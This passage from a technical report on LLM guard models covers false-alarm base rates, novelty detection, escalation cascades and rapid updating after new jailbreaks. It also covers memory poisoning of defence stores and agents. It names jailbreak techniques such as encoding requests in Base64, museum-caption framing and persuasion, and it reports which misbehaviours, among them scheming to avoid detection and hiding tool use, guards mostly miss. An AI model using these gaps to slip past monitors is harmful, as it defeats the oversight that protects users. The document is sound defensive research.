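| 0.1% | 955 | 999 | 48.9% |
| 0.01% | 955 | 100 | 90.5% |

With a 3.5% false alarm rate, catching every attack would raise the share of alarms that are real attacks only from 2.7% to 2.8%. Stefan Axelsson made this argument about computer networks in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) and concluded that the false alarm rate is what limits an intrusion detector's usefulness.

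Bista and colleagues saw the same effect when they changed the share of phishing and spam in their test emails. With a conventionally tuned threshold, 99.2% of a small trained classifier's alarms were correct when about half the emails were phishing or spam, but this fell to 70.7% when only 2% of the emails were.

An alarm that is right 2.7% of the time can still be useful. The flagged inputs in the first row are about 27 times as likely to be attacks as inputs in general, so they are worth checking again. They shouldn't be blocked on the alarm alone, because 97 of every 100 blocked inputs would be harmless. Having people read all 35,920 flagged inputs would take about 1,200 hours at two minutes each.

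### What novelty detection adds to a guard model

Even a well-chosen threshold helps little if attacks score below it. Feng and colleagues built a benchmark called MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution) to measure how much novelty detectors add to a guard model when failures are unfamiliar.

Commercial guard models are trained on so much data that it is hard to find a failure that is new to them. Feng and colleagues therefore trained their own guard models on conversations that left out seven kinds of failure. To check for leaks, they had a language model search samples of the training data for the defining feature of each kind. It usually flagged fewer than 1% of conversations, and most of those flags were mistakes. Similar material probably still appeared in the underlying models' general training, before they were trained to label conversations as safe or unsafe.

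The researchers added each novelty score to the guard model's score, with a weight:

combined score = guard score + λ × novelty score

λ was the largest value that did not reduce detection of familiar unsafe conversations, so choosing it did not involve the seven unfamiliar kinds. Every threshold allowed a false positive rate of 1% on familiar, safe conversations. The table shows the percentage of conversations each combination flagged with the 9-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2. The averages in the second-to-last row are calculated from the rows above.

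| Test set | Guard alone | With perplexity | With Mahalanobis | With both |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Jailbreaks | 46.3 | 61.1 | 64.7 | 70.0 |
| Pretending that a missing or failed tool worked | 0.6 | 0.1 | 2.7 | 0.7 |
| Hiding tool use from the user | 2.8 | 0.1 | 8.5 | 2.2 |
| Writing insecure code | 0.0 | 0.1 | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| Scheming to avoid detection | 37.1 | 45.7 | 47.7 | 51.4 |
| Extreme flattery and agreement | 49.9 | 58.6 | 53.8 | 59.9 |
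| Trying to control the user | 82.7 | 88.1 | 87.8 | 89.7 |
| Average of the seven | 31.3 | 36.3 | 38.1 | 39.2 |
| Harmless Swahili (false alarms) | 0.0 | 10.9 | 98.4 | 97.8 |

Feng and colleagues report that novelty detectors raise average detection from 39% to 45%. Those averages include the familiar unsafe conversations, of which the guard model alone caught 90.8%. For the seven unfamiliar kinds, detection rises from 31.3% to 39.2%, so the best combination still misses about 61%. It misses more than 97% of conversations in each of the two tool-use sets and the insecure code set.

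Perplexity probably fails on tool use because a false claim about one tool call adds only a few surprising words to a long conversation. Training five guard models and using the highest of their scores did not help either. Their outputs were so similar that the group behaved much like a single model, and average detection fell slightly.

The paper also claims that adding novelty detection helps more than using a guard model 20 times larger. This comparison comes from the Qwen2.5 models, where the 1.5-billion-parameter guard with both detectors averaged 36.7% and the 32-billion-parameter guard alone averaged 36.0%. The result did not hold for Gemma 2, where the smallest guard with both detectors averaged 34.8% and the largest guard alone averaged 40.4%. These averages again include the familiar set.

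An operator could get a similar gain without a novelty detector by accepting more false alarms from the guard. When Feng and colleagues allowed the Gemma guard a 2% false positive rate, its average detection rose from 38.8% to 44.1%. Which option raises fewer false alarms depends on how much benign traffic is unfamiliar. The guard with both detectors flags nearly all harmless Swahili. If the guard alone still flags almost none of it at the 2% setting, the combination raises more false alarms in total once about 1% of benign traffic resembles the Swahili set.

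Perplexity alone may work better for a service that handles many languages. It achieved most of the improvement on the seven kinds of failure, with a false alarm rate on Swahili of 10.9% instead of 98.4%. But Feng and colleagues tested only one unfamiliar language, so the advantage may not extend to others.

### Responses to an unfamiliar input

A system can do more with an unfamiliar input than block it. The table lists the main options, which an operator can combine.

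| Response | Cost | When it fits | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decode or translate, then check again | Very little for common encodings, a model call for translation | The form of the text is unfamiliar | The system does not know the code, or translation loses the harmful meaning |
| Escalate to a stronger check | More computing and a short delay | The stronger check can recognise things the first cannot | Both checks have the same blind spot |
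| Inspect the output | Computing throughout the answer | The answer itself could cause harm | The answer is in code, or the harm comes from an action |
| Answer without tools | Some tasks remain unfinished | The system can send messages, delete files or spend money | The text of the answer is harmful |
| Ask the user | An extra step | The request is ambiguous, or a document may have triggered an action the user did not want | Attackers lie, and other users approve requests out of habit |
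| Hold for human review | Staff time, a long delay and less privacy | Alarms are few and the possible harm is severe | Reviewers have too many alarms or cannot read the language |
| Block | A lost answer for every false alarm | A miss would be very costly and milder responses are not enough | Harmless users lose the service, while attackers rephrase and try again |
| Log | Storage and less privacy | The possible harm is small, or the operator needs examples | The attack succeeds, and nobody may read the log |

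Decoding is a good first step because it can make an unfamiliar input familiar. *Reflex-Guard* (Ahmed, Borsha and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a filter that scores a prompt's embedding for harm from 0 to 1 and raises an alarm at 0.25. Without decoding, the filter caught 7 of 100 harmful prompts written in Base64, and their average score was 0.09. With decoding, it caught all 100, and the average rose to 0.63. Decoding took less than a tenth of a millisecond.

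A large gain is plausible because decoding recovers the plain request that the classifier has learned to recognise. But the researchers report no test on harmless Base64 text, so the filter might also flag much of that after decoding. The method cannot help with a private code that the system cannot reverse. The system should also score the original text as well as the decoded version and act on the higher score, in case decoding or translation loses something.

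Some of the paper's other figures contradict each other. Ahmed and colleagues also tested DrAttack, which splits a harmful request into parts and places them in a harmless-looking template. The filter caught none of 60 such prompts at the usual threshold, but reportedly caught all of them at 0.03 with no false alarms. Yet the paper also gives the DrAttack scores as 0.019 to 0.023, which are too low to be caught at 0.03. The figures for harmless prompts conflict too. The paper gives their highest score as 0.027, which would mean no false alarms at 0.25, but the precision it reports at that threshold implies that the filter flagged 5% to 6% of them. These conflicts are a reason to test the 0.03 threshold before adopting it.

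Inspecting the output can catch attacks that are unreadable in the input. Cunningham and colleagues describe attackers who scattered pieces of a harmful question across the functions of a computer program and asked the model to put them together. Such attacks often became detectable once the model began to answer, because it had to reassemble the question. Attackers can respond by asking the model to disguise its answer too, though this tends to make the model less capable. In a test of two attacks that disguised both question and answer, Claude Opus 4's accuracy on difficult science questions fell from 74.2% to 49% with one and 32.3% with the other.

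### How a production system escalates

Cunningham and colleagues' final system, built to guard Claude Sonnet 4.5, uses escalation to keep both computation and refusals low. Its first stage is a linear probe, a very small classifier that reads the main model's internal activations while the model writes. The main model has already computed these activations, so the probe adds almost no computation. For a 27-billion-parameter model, the researchers estimate that a probe needs about 377,000 calculations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier.

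When the probe's score passes a threshold, the exchange goes to a second classifier, which the researchers made by further training Claude Haiku 4.5. The system then combines the two raw scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

In a month-long trial on real traffic, the probe escalated about 550 of every 10,000 exchanges, and the system flagged about 5 for refusal. Refusing every escalated exchange would have meant about 110 times as many refusals. The probe can have a low threshold because a false alarm at that stage usually adds only some extra computing. The whole system used 3.5% as much computing as the previous generation of filters.

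Testers spent about 1,700 hours making roughly 198,000 attempts to break the system. They found one serious weakness, meaning an attack that got detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions. The previous generation had 13 such weaknesses in 695,000 attempts. At that rate, we would expect about four in 198,000, so finding only one is encouraging but could be partly luck.

Like other cascades, this one does not send a new attack to the second classifier if the first stage scores it as safe. An operator could reduce this risk by also escalating inputs with high novelty scores. If the novelty detector flagged 3.5% of benign traffic, as AdaptiveGuard's did in its test, escalations would rise from about 550 to at most about 900 per 10,000. Cunningham and colleagues did not test this addition, and it would help only if the second classifier could recognise the attack. Their results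 give some reason to use a different kind of classifier at each stage, because the probe's scores correlated less with a separate classifier's scores than two separate classifiers' scores did with each other.

### Choosing a response by its cost

The best response depends on how likely an input is to be harmful and how much each kind of mistake costs. Let q be the probability of harm, M the cost of a miss and F the cost of a false alarm. Allowing the input has an expected cost of q × M, while blocking it has an expected cost of (1 − q) × F. Blocking is cheaper when:

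q > F ÷ (F + M)

The operator of a writing assistant that can only produce text might judge a miss, such as an offensive poem, to be 5 times as bad as refusing a harmless request. Blocking then makes sense only if the probability of harm is above 1 in 6, or about 17%. For an agent that can make bank payments, the operator might judge a miss to be 2,000 times as bad as a false alarm. The cut-off is then 1 in 2,001, or about 0.05%.

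In the report's first example, 1.6% of the unfamiliar inputs that passed the filter were harmful. That is too low to justify blocking such inputs in the writing assistant but more than high enough in the payment agent.

Other responses may cost less than either allowing or blocking. Suppose a stronger check costs 0.05 per input, catches 80% of harmful inputs and wrongly blocks 5% of harmless ones. Suppose also that answering without tools costs a harmless user 0.3, because they have to make the payment themselves, and prevents 99% of the harm. With a false alarm costing 1 and a 1.6% probability of harm, the expected costs are:

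| Response | Writing assistant | Payment agent |
|---|---:|---:|
| Allow | 0.08 | 32.00 |
| Escalate | 0.12 | 6.50 |
| Answer without tools | Not applicable | 0.62 |
| Block | 0.98 | 0.98 |

The writing assistant should allow the input and perhaps log it. The payment agent should answer without tools, which is less harmful than blocking because the user still gets some help. Escalation is too risky for the payment agent because the stronger check misses one attack in five. Among allowing, escalating and blocking, escalating is the least harmful option when a miss is between about 8 and 276 times as harmful as a false alarm.

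The weak point of this calculation is q, because nobody can measure how often a new kind of attack will appear. However, the operator often needs to know only whether q is above or below the cut-off. In each example, any estimate between 0.1% and 10% leads to the same choice between allowing and blocking.

### Who bears the false alarms

A low overall false alarm rate can hide a very high one for a small group. Suppose 0.5% of a service's harmless messages are in Swahili and the system flags 98.4% of them, as Feng and colleagues' Mahalanobis combination did. If it flags 0.5% of the other harmless messages, the overall rate is still about 1%. If the service blocks flagged messages, Swahili speakers can hardly use it, even though the operator has met a 1% target.

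These false alarms also fall repeatedly on the same people. If they were spread at random, a user would see one in about every 100 messages, but a Swahili speaker would see one almost every time, and rephrasing the question in Swahili would probably not help. Even escalation would make the service slower for them than for everyone else.

Ahmed and colleagues suggest using their much lower threshold when a prompt contains phrases such as "For educational purposes", because attackers use them as cover. Like speakers of less common languages, students and teachers are at risk, because they use the same phrases honestly and would face a stricter check for describing what they are doing.

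An operator should therefore measure false alarms separately for each language and for common kinds of use. Adding examples from an affected group can greatly reduce its false alarms. In Feng and colleagues' test, the 20 Swahili conversations did this with no loss in average detection, but the false alarm rate was still 7.6%, more than seven times the 1% target. The operator also has to know that a group is affected before collecting examples from it.

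Another option is to set a separate conformal threshold for each language, which would bring the expected false alarm rate down to 1% in each. A 1% target requires at least 99 harmless calibration examples per language. The threshold for Swahili would have to be much higher than the one for English, so an attack that stood out only because it was in Swahili would pass. The guard model would then have to recognise the harm, either by understanding Swahili or by reading a translation.

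## Updating the defence after a new attack

Some new attacks will succeed however an operator treats unfamiliar inputs. The operator can still stop later attempts by adding the attack to the defence. To do this, somebody has to notice the attack, label it as harmful, work out which features later versions will share, write those features into the defence, and release the change.

### From a successful attack to a released update

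Suppose people discover that a chat assistant will answer dangerous questions if they ask for the answer as a museum caption. The trick is new to the input filter, which lets these requests through.

Noticing the attack is the hardest step, because it raised no alarm. The operator might hear about it from a user or a paid security researcher, or find it by checking the model's answers or reading a sample of the traffic that passed the filter. These methods can also miss an attack, in which case it never enters the memory and the defence doesn't improve, however often the attack is repeated. More frequent updates don't help, because they only add protection against attacks that reviewers can recognise.

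A person or a reviewer model then decides whether the exchange was harmful. Because attacks are rare, even an accurate reviewer model can flag more harmless exchanges than real attacks, so a person should check the flagged exchanges before the system learns from them.

Generalising from an attack means deciding what future versions will have in common with it. An entry about museum captions on one particular poison will miss the same trick with another poison, while an entry about museum captions in general will block requests from museum staff. Both descriptions fit the one example the operator has, so the operator can't tell from it which is better.

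The operator, or a model, then writes the entry into a store or trains the guard model on it. A new entry can duplicate an old one or overwrite one that still worked. Testing the new version on old attacks and ordinary traffic would catch some of these mistakes, but the attack keeps succeeding while the tests run. Membrane, the memory that pairs conditions for blocking with conditions for allowing, has no trial stage, so the next lookup can use each new cell. Choi and colleagues point out that a guard model needs retraining, redeployment and testing, so its operator can usually update it only once per release.

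### How many attacks succeed first

A simple estimate shows how much noticing and speed each matter. Let q be the chance that somebody notices any one successful attack. On average, 1 ÷ q attacks succeed up to and including the first one noticed, and more succeed while the operator prepares the update:

expected successful attacks before protection = 1 ÷ q + (attack rate × update delay)

Suppose somebody notices 1 in 20 successful attacks (q = 0.05), 20 attacks succeed every hour, and an update takes 6 hours. On average, 20 attacks succeed by the time one is noticed, and another 120 succeed during the update, for a total of 140. The table changes one of these numbers at a time.

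| Illustrative case | Up to the first one noticed | During the update | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| As above | 20 | 120 | 140 |
| The update takes 1 hour | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Somebody notices half of all successes | 2 | 120 | 122 |
| Somebody notices 1 success in 1,000 | 1,000 | 120 | 1,120 |
| One attack succeeds per day | 20 | 0.25 | About 20 |

A faster update helps most when an attack has spread widely and somebody notices it early. For a rare attack, almost all the exposure comes before anyone notices. A careful attacker who succeeds once a day would be able to use the attack for about 20 days before anyone noticed.

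The estimate assumes a constant attack rate, so it is too low for an attack that is still spreading. It also assumes that the update needs only one example and then works completely. If the update needs k examples, the first term becomes k ÷ q.

An average value of q can also be misleading. Suppose reviewers notice 10% of successful attacks for half of all new attack types and none for the other half. The average is 5%, as in the first row, but attacks of the types they never notice continue indefinitely.

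### Learning from one example

In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) proposed making this cycle a main line of defence. They argued that attackers had broken even the best fixed defences, some within hours of release, so developers should also get good at noticing new jailbreaks and blocking them quickly.

The benchmark has six attack strategies, each in an original and an altered version. For one strategy, the defence is given requests written in a Caesar cipher or as character codes and must then also block requests in Morse code. Some alterations are smaller. Another strategy fills the prompt with examples of a model giving harmful answers, and its altered version has more of them.

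The main technique is jailbreak proliferation, in which a language model summarises how one observed jailbreak works and writes similar ones for other harmful goals, with up to 1,000 attempts for each strategy. The researchers used these jailbreaks in five ways, including writing text-matching patterns and adding the most similar examples to the guard model's instructions. Fine-tuning the guard model on them worked best. With one observed example per strategy, it cut the average attack success rate by a factor of more than 240 for the original versions of the attacks and more than 15 for the altered versions, with only a small rise in refusals of benign requests.

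Proliferation accounted for much of this. Averaged over original and altered versions, the fine-tuned guard let through about 12% of attacks when trained on repeated copies of the single example and about 1.3% when trained on the full set of variations. The automatically written patterns also did well on the original versions but much worse on the altered ones, presumably because they relied more on exact wording.

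These results cover only what happens after the operator notices an attack. Peng and colleagues did not measure how long noticing would take. They assumed that the operator could identify harmful answers after sending them, and used a large model's verdicts as the truth. They also warn that rapid response may be inadequate if a single answer can cause substantial harm. In the illustration above, 140 successes might be tolerable if each produced an offensive poem, but not if each produced usable instructions for a weapon.

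Three later systems, introduced in earlier sections, automate more of the cycle. They differ in what starts an update and what it changes.

| Step | AdaptiveGuard | Hu and Hooi's rule memory | Membrane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | A novelty detector flags the input | A judge model gives the answer a high harm score | A reviewer model reads each exchange |
| Label | No method described for real use | The judge's score, unless the input classifier said "benign" | The reviewer's verdict |
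| Generalise | Training on the flagged prompts | A model describes the attack's wrapper | A model writes conditions for blocking and allowing |
| Write | A small set of weights | A text rule, with at most four per type of wrapper | A memory cell, with at most 200 in total |
| Release | After each update | Before the next input | Before the next lookup |

### AdaptiveGuard and the missing labels

When AdaptiveGuard's detector flags an input as out-of-distribution, the system trains the guard model on that input. It uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small number of additional ones. One update takes about 0.6 seconds, so training adds almost nothing to the delay between a new attack and the updated defence.

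Yang and colleagues tested how quickly AdaptiveGuard adapts to new attacks, using 992 jailbreaks from ten attack methods. For each method, they kept 50 prompts for testing and gave the model the rest one at a time, updating it after each. AdaptiveGuard reached its best detection rate after a median of 2 updates (range 2 to 38). LlamaGuard, trained with the same method, needed a median of 4 (range 4 to 44). Attacks based on fixed templates took the fewest updates, while Base64 and Zulu attacks took more and often levelled off at a lower detection rate.

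The difference between 2 and 4 examples matters more when attacks are hard to notice. With q = 0.05, about 40 attacks would succeed before somebody noticed 2, and about 80 before somebody noticed 4. If the defence needed 38 examples, the attack would succeed about 760 times before somebody noticed enough of them.

The experiment leaves out the labelling step. All 992 prompts were known jailbreaks that the detector had already flagged, so the researchers knew to label every one "unsafe". In real use, a flag means only that an input is unfamiliar, and the paper describes no way to determine whether it is harmful.

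The system needs an independent reviewer to label flagged inputs. Labelling them all "unsafe" would make most of the system's lessons wrong, because most of the detector's alarms are false when attacks are rare. Using the guard model's own verdicts as labels would teach the system that every attack the guard had missed was safe. Review would probably take far longer than the 0.6 seconds of training.

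The test also can't show whether the model learned to recognise the attack or only its format, because none of the harmless prompts were in Base64 or Zulu. The 50 test prompts for each method were all attacks, and the separate check on ordinary prompts reused the plain requests from the detector's own test.

### Rules that depend on two detections

Hu and Hooi's system starts from the main model's answer, which is better evidence of harm than the input's unfamiliarity. It learns from an attack only if both its input classifier and its judge recognise it, so it can't learn from attacks that either one misses.

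If the classifier recognises the wrapper in 80% of successful attacks and the judge catches half of the harmful answers, the chance of detecting each successful attack is 40%, assuming their mistakes are independent. The mistakes may be correlated, because the judge runs on the same model as the rest of the system.

To measure how fast the system learns, Hu and Hooi started with an empty memory and sent attacks in batches of 20, using Google's Gemini-3-Flash-Preview as the model. After the first batch, the attack success rate was near zero for all four attacks. Each stream contained a single family of attacks, so the first good rule about a wrapper fitted almost every later prompt, which would explain the result.

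Some of the totals are hard to reconcile with that account. Hu and Hooi say that successes before the first rule count toward the reported rates. If each stream used all 520 harmful requests in their collection, a single success would give a rate of 0.19%, yet they report 0.1% for three of the four attacks on Gemini. That is less than one success per stream, so it is unclear what the system learned its first rule from. The rates on the two smaller models are mostly higher, and not all of them raise this problem.

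A system that learns from its own failures also learns slowly from attacks that seldom work. Without a defence, only 5.1% of attacks by one method, CodeChameleon, succeeded against Gemini. At that rate, about a third of batches of 20 attacks would contain no success, so the system would learn nothing from them. This matters little for a single batch, but a patient attacker with a low success rate would have a long time before the system added its first rule.

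### How Membrane decides what to write

Membrane learns from two kinds of mistake, harmful requests that the guard let through and harmless ones that it refused. A language model called the memory planner reads the exchange, the verdict on it and the cells that the lookup retrieved. It then chooses one of four actions:

- Create a new cell if no retrieved cell covers the case.
- Update a retrieved cell by strengthening its conditions for blocking after a missed attack, or widening its conditions for allowing after a wrongful refusal.
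- Delete a retrieved cell that misled the guard.
- Skip the case if a retrieved cell already covers it well enough.

The action depends on more than the verdict. After a missed attack, for example, the planner should update a cell that already describes the method instead of adding another, so that the memory doesn't fill up with near-copies.

The planner must create a cell whenever the lookup returns nothing, but this rule may apply only when the memory is empty. As described earlier, the lookup passes on the two most similar cells even when the critic has rejected every candidate. If the planner receives those two cells, a new attack gets its own cell only if the planner determines that neither fits. If it wrongly chooses "skip", the memory stays unchanged even though the reviewer detected the attack.

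A second model writes the cell's text, and ordinary code checks the result. The code rejects cells with invalid fields, near-duplicates of existing cells (a cosine distance below 0.15), and any that would take the memory past its limit of 200 cells. Once the memory is full, it apparently can't accept a new cell until the planner deletes an old one. An operator should monitor rejected writes, since each could be an attack that somebody noticed but the system did not store.

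### Membrane on a live stream

Choi and colleagues tested these updates on attacks missing from the memory. They withheld one of six attack methods, built a small memory from the other five, and sent the system a stream of prompts made with the withheld method. Each harmful prompt had a benign counterpart, giving 320 of each on HarmBench and 176 on AgentHarm, a set of tasks for tool-using agents. The guard decided on each prompt before the system could learn from it, and no request appeared twice. The researchers ran each stream in 15 random orders on HarmBench and 8 on AgentHarm.

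A reviewer model from a different family than the guard judged each exchange without seeing the benchmark's labels. Using the true labels instead changed the final score by at most 1.6 points for any attack on HarmBench, so the reviewer's mistakes had little effect on the score there.

The table compares the same starting memory with updates off and on. The second figure in each pair was measured at the end of the stream. The score again combines the harmful prompts blocked with the benign prompts admitted, so it already reflects the accompanying rise in refusals.

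| Withheld attack | HarmBench: attacks admitted (%) | HarmBench: score | AgentHarm: attacks admitted (%) | AgentHarm: score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| PAIR | 17.2 → 16.4 | 88.5 → 88.9 | 42.0 → 23.2 | 72.3 → 82.6 |
| PAP | 46.6 → 27.0 | 69.0 → 82.4 | 73.9 → 34.5 | 41.0 → 73.2 |
| TAP | 15.9 → 8.0 | 90.1 → 93.7 | 27.8 → 14.3 | 80.5 → 85.3 |
| ReNeLLM | 13.4 → 3.2 | 91.6 → 96.6 | 31.2 → 1.8 | 78.9 → 92.3 |
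| FlipAttack | 15.0 → 0.7 | 89.7 → 97.2 | 33.0 → 6.5 | 77.6 → 87.6 |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 32.8 → 20.7 | 79.6 → 86.9 | 53.4 → 39.9 | 62.6 → 72.3 |

The score improved by more than the statistical uncertainty in 11 of the 12 streams. The largest gain was 32.2 points, for PAP (persuasion) on AgentHarm. The smallest was 0.4 points, for PAIR on HarmBench, which could be chance. Of the three systems, this one provides the most direct evidence that a defence can learn a new attack while in use, because its reviewer had to find the attacks itself.

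Despite the updates, Membrane still admitted more than a third of persuasion attacks on AgentHarm at the end of the stream. The results don't include the number of attacks that succeeded during the stream. If the success rate for persuasion stayed between its starting and final values, 61 to 130 of the 176 attacks got through.

The conditions were also easier than in a real service. The reviewer read every exchange, and half of the prompts, counting harmful and harmless ones together, were attacks that used a single method. An operator with millions of inputs may be able to review only a sample, which lowers the chance of noticing each successful attack.

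Choi and colleagues also supplied the benign counterparts, and they acknowledge that proposing one during use is a separate problem. A real attack doesn't come with a benign counterpart, so a model would have to write one. The counterparts matter because, in the earlier comparison of memory formats, the guard refused about three times as many benign prompts without them.

They also fine-tuned the same guard model on examples of the other five attacks, and it averaged 88.9 on the withheld HarmBench attacks. Membrane scored 90.9 by the end of the stream, but it had by then learned from the withheld attack, so the comparison does not show that writing to memory beats fine-tuning. With its updates switched off, Membrane scored 84.8. The fine-tuned guard therefore did better when neither had seen the attack, although it also refused far more benign prompts. A fair test would let both learn from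 the same stream.

Memory has practical advantages over fine-tuning, even if the two turn out to score similarly. A new memory cell affects only the inputs that retrieve it, and a person can read and delete it. Fine-tuning changes the weights used for every decision, so an operator can't easily undo one bad update.

### How far one entry reaches

A defence can protect users sooner if it needs fewer entries for each new kind of attack. Membrane's score on HarmBench rose by about 20 points after it learned from 7 harmful requests, each paired with a benign counterpart, and by 32.6 points after 80. On AgentHarm, the first 8 pairs raised the score by 7.3 points, out of an eventual gain of 10.7. Choi and colleagues explain that most of the gain comes from the early cells because later examples of a known strategy mostly refine existing ones.

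They also cite the earlier test of a memory built from one attack and tried on another. It scored 80.8 on HarmBench and 69.5 on AgentHarm, which is 87% and 88% of the score when the two attacks were the same. They present this as evidence that a cell describes a strategy that several attacks share.

Those percentages overstate the transfer, because a guard with no memory also scores well above zero. In a separate test, the guard alone averaged 60.5 on HarmBench and 71.5 on AgentHarm. Measured from those baselines, a memory of a different attack provided about 63% of the improvement on HarmBench and none on AgentHarm.

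The comparison is rough because the averages for the guard alone came from a later version of the system and include plain harmful requests, which are probably easier to catch than jailbreaks. Even so, the AgentHarm result is a reason to doubt that learning one attack on an agent does much to stop a different one. Transfer to persuasion attacks was especially weak on AgentHarm, whichever other attack the memory came from.

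### Are new attacks made of old parts?

If most new attacks reuse old techniques, a defence could prepare for them before they appear. Dabas, Huynh and colleagues (2026) propose in *Adversarial Déjà Vu* that new attacks largely do. They built a dictionary of techniques, which they call skills, from earlier jailbreaks and tried to describe later jailbreaks as combinations of a few entries. These descriptions worked well and improved as the dictionary covered more skills.

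One of the altered attacks in *Rapid Response* combines two techniques that were already known. It leads a conversation gradually toward a forbidden subject, as the original attack does, and also encodes the user's messages, for example in Base64.

Dabas and colleagues then trained a model on varied combinations of skills instead of on separate attacks. They report that it resisted unseen attacks much better, including attacks spread over several turns, while over-refusal stayed low. Covering more skills mattered, and adding more data alone was not enough.

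An operator could apply the same idea to updates. Fifty known techniques form 1,225 pairs, and a language model could write test prompts for all of them in advance. When somebody notices a 51st technique, the operator needs only 50 more pairs to combine it with the others. This method would complement Peng and colleagues' proliferation, which varies the harmful goal but keeps the technique.

The hypothesis is easier to support as a description of attacks than as a way to detect them. A researcher who already knows that a prompt is a jailbreak can look for old techniques in it, but a filter has to work out whether the prompt is a jailbreak at all. One known technique can also hide another, as when an encoding makes the words of a familiar role-play unreadable. The combination may then match neither technique's entry in the memory.

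The choice of attacks may also favour the hypothesis. Researchers who publish jailbreaks often build on one another's methods, so published attacks may share more techniques than attacks that criminals develop in private. A guard can miss most attacks that use a technique its memory covers poorly. In Membrane's streams, the guard had cells from five other attacks in its memory but still admitted 73.9% of persuasion attacks on AgentHarm before it began to learn from them.

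Even if nearly all new attacks recombine known techniques, a few will contain a technique that no dictionary lists. Generating combinations in advance can't produce that technique, so somebody still has to notice the first attacks that use it.

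## Preventing harmful updates: poisoning, over-refusal and forgetting

Learning from an attack can make a defence worse. An attacker may have planted the example the defence learns from, which is called memory poisoning. Even a genuine example can lead the defence to refuse harmless requests that resemble it. An update can also cause forgetting, in which the defence gets worse at judging inputs it used to handle well.

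### Two ways to plant a false entry

The damage an attacker can do depends on their access. Anyone who can use a service can try to make its learning loop write a false entry, but that entry has to pass the same checks as a genuine one. An attacker who can write directly to the store avoids those checks, but first needs something like a stolen password or a dishonest employee.

Choi and colleagues tested both kinds of access on Membrane, their memory that pairs conditions for blocking requests with conditions for allowing them. They built a clean memory from 80 HarmBench requests and their benign counterparts, then added false entries at rates of 10% and 20%. Some entries marked harmless requests as attacks to make the guard refuse more, while others marked attacks as harmless to make it admit more.

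| Attacker's access and poison rate | Benign requests refused, when entries aimed to cause refusals | Attacks admitted, when entries aimed to let them through |
|---|---:|---:|
| No poison | 10.8% | 2.1% |
| Learning loop, 10% | 10.8% | 2.1% |
| Learning loop, 20% | 15.4% | 2.5% |
| Direct writes, 10% | 22.1% | 1.2% |
| Direct writes, 20% | 32.1% | 2.1% |
| Direct writes at a tenth of the weight, 10% | 10.0% | 2.1% |
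| Direct writes at a tenth of the weight, 20% | 10.8% | 2.1% |

The attack success rate never rose above 2.5%, but direct writes at the higher rate tripled refusals of benign requests. Choi and colleagues explain that the guard treats retrieved cells as background and still makes its own decision. In this test, an attacker with write access could make the guard refuse benign requests but could not make it vulnerable to jailbreaks.

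The percentages are all consistent with a sample of 240 prompts. If that is the sample size, 2.5% is 6 attacks, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 5%. A small increase in successful attacks could therefore have gone unnoticed. The rise in refusals, from 26 prompts to 77, is much too large to be chance.

It is less clear how often the false cells reached the guard. The paper reports that at most 9.2% of the retrieved sets of cells contained false cells, and that the retrieval critic removed 33% to 44% of those false cells. Exposure that low is hard to reconcile with a 21-point rise in refusals, so 9.2% may instead be the false cells' share of all individual cells retrieved.

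Choi and colleagues did not test an attacker who has both the guard's instructions and access to the store, and they warn that such an attacker could target the conditions for allowing requests. They also did not test poisoning on agents. A false condition could do more harm in the agent version, where a request that clearly matches a cell's safe-action condition should pass even if it otherwise looks unsafe.

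### Why a tenth of the weight works

Membrane ranks cells by similarity multiplied by weight. Its similarity score runs from 0 to 1, so a cell with a weight of 0.1 cannot score above 0.1. A trusted cell scores higher than that unless its cosine similarity to the input is below −0.8, which would be very unusual for two texts. If there are enough trusted cells to fill the candidate list, lowering a cell's weight to 0.1 effectively excludes it. In the test, the lookup never returned a down-weighted cell.

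The same rule would exclude a correct new cell until somebody vetted it and raised its weight. Cells written by the learning loop have full weight by default, and Choi and colleagues tested the lower weight only on direct writes. An operator could apply the lower weight to every new cell, but Membrane would then lose much of its ability to learn between inputs. The rule also fails if an attacker can change the weights or the record of where each cell came from, so the operator should protect these separately from the text.

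Checking where a memory entry came from can stop attacks that checking its content misses. *SAFE-Mem* (2026) describes a test on EHRAgent, an agent that answers questions about patient records by writing code. Several users shared the agent's memory, and one of them planted records that led it to look up the wrong patient for another user. The agent drafted code for the wrong patient on 72.4% of the victim's questions. None of that code ran, because a check blocked it when the patient identifier came only from another user's entries. Without that check, 44.4% of the attacks ran.

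Defences that judged records by their content removed none of the planted ones. Isolating users from one another also stopped every attack, but it removed 71.4% of the memories that harmless questions would have retrieved, compared with 2.0% for *SAFE-Mem*. The operator of a defence memory could use the idea by applying an entry based on one customer's reports only to that customer until a reviewer confirms it.

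### How correct entries cause refusals

A system can refuse more benign requests even if every entry in its memory describes a real attack. In Membrane's live streams, where the system learned a withheld attack while in use, the share of benign requests refused rose in 11 of 12 cases. The average rose from 3.4% to 4.5% on HarmBench and from about 6% to 14% on AgentHarm, and the share rose from 5.1% to 17.0% in the stream of persuasion attacks.

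Choi and colleagues argue that the small starting memory was too permissive, and that updating brought refusals close to the level of a fully built memory. The HarmBench results support this, but on AgentHarm the final refusal rate was higher than the fully built memory's for all six attacks, averaging 13.8% compared with about 10%. Each AgentHarm stream ended after 176 pairs, so it is unknown whether refusals would have kept rising.

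The score that Choi and colleagues use weights blocking attacks and admitting benign requests equally, but a real service receives far more benign requests than attacks. Suppose an agent receives 1,000,000 tasks, of which 1,000 are persuasion attacks. At the rates in that stream, the agent with the updates would stop 394 more attacks but refuse about 119,000 more harmless tasks, or roughly 300 for each additional attack stopped. The real number of extra refusals would probably be lower, because the harmless tasks in the test were counterparts of harmful ones and most everyday tasks look less suspicious.

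Pairing examples with benign counterparts limits the problem. When Choi and colleagues removed this pairing from the learning process, refusals on AgentHarm rose from 6.3% to 26.2%. The guard also admitted slightly more attacks (28.3%, up from 25.9%), so the extra refusals did not improve protection.

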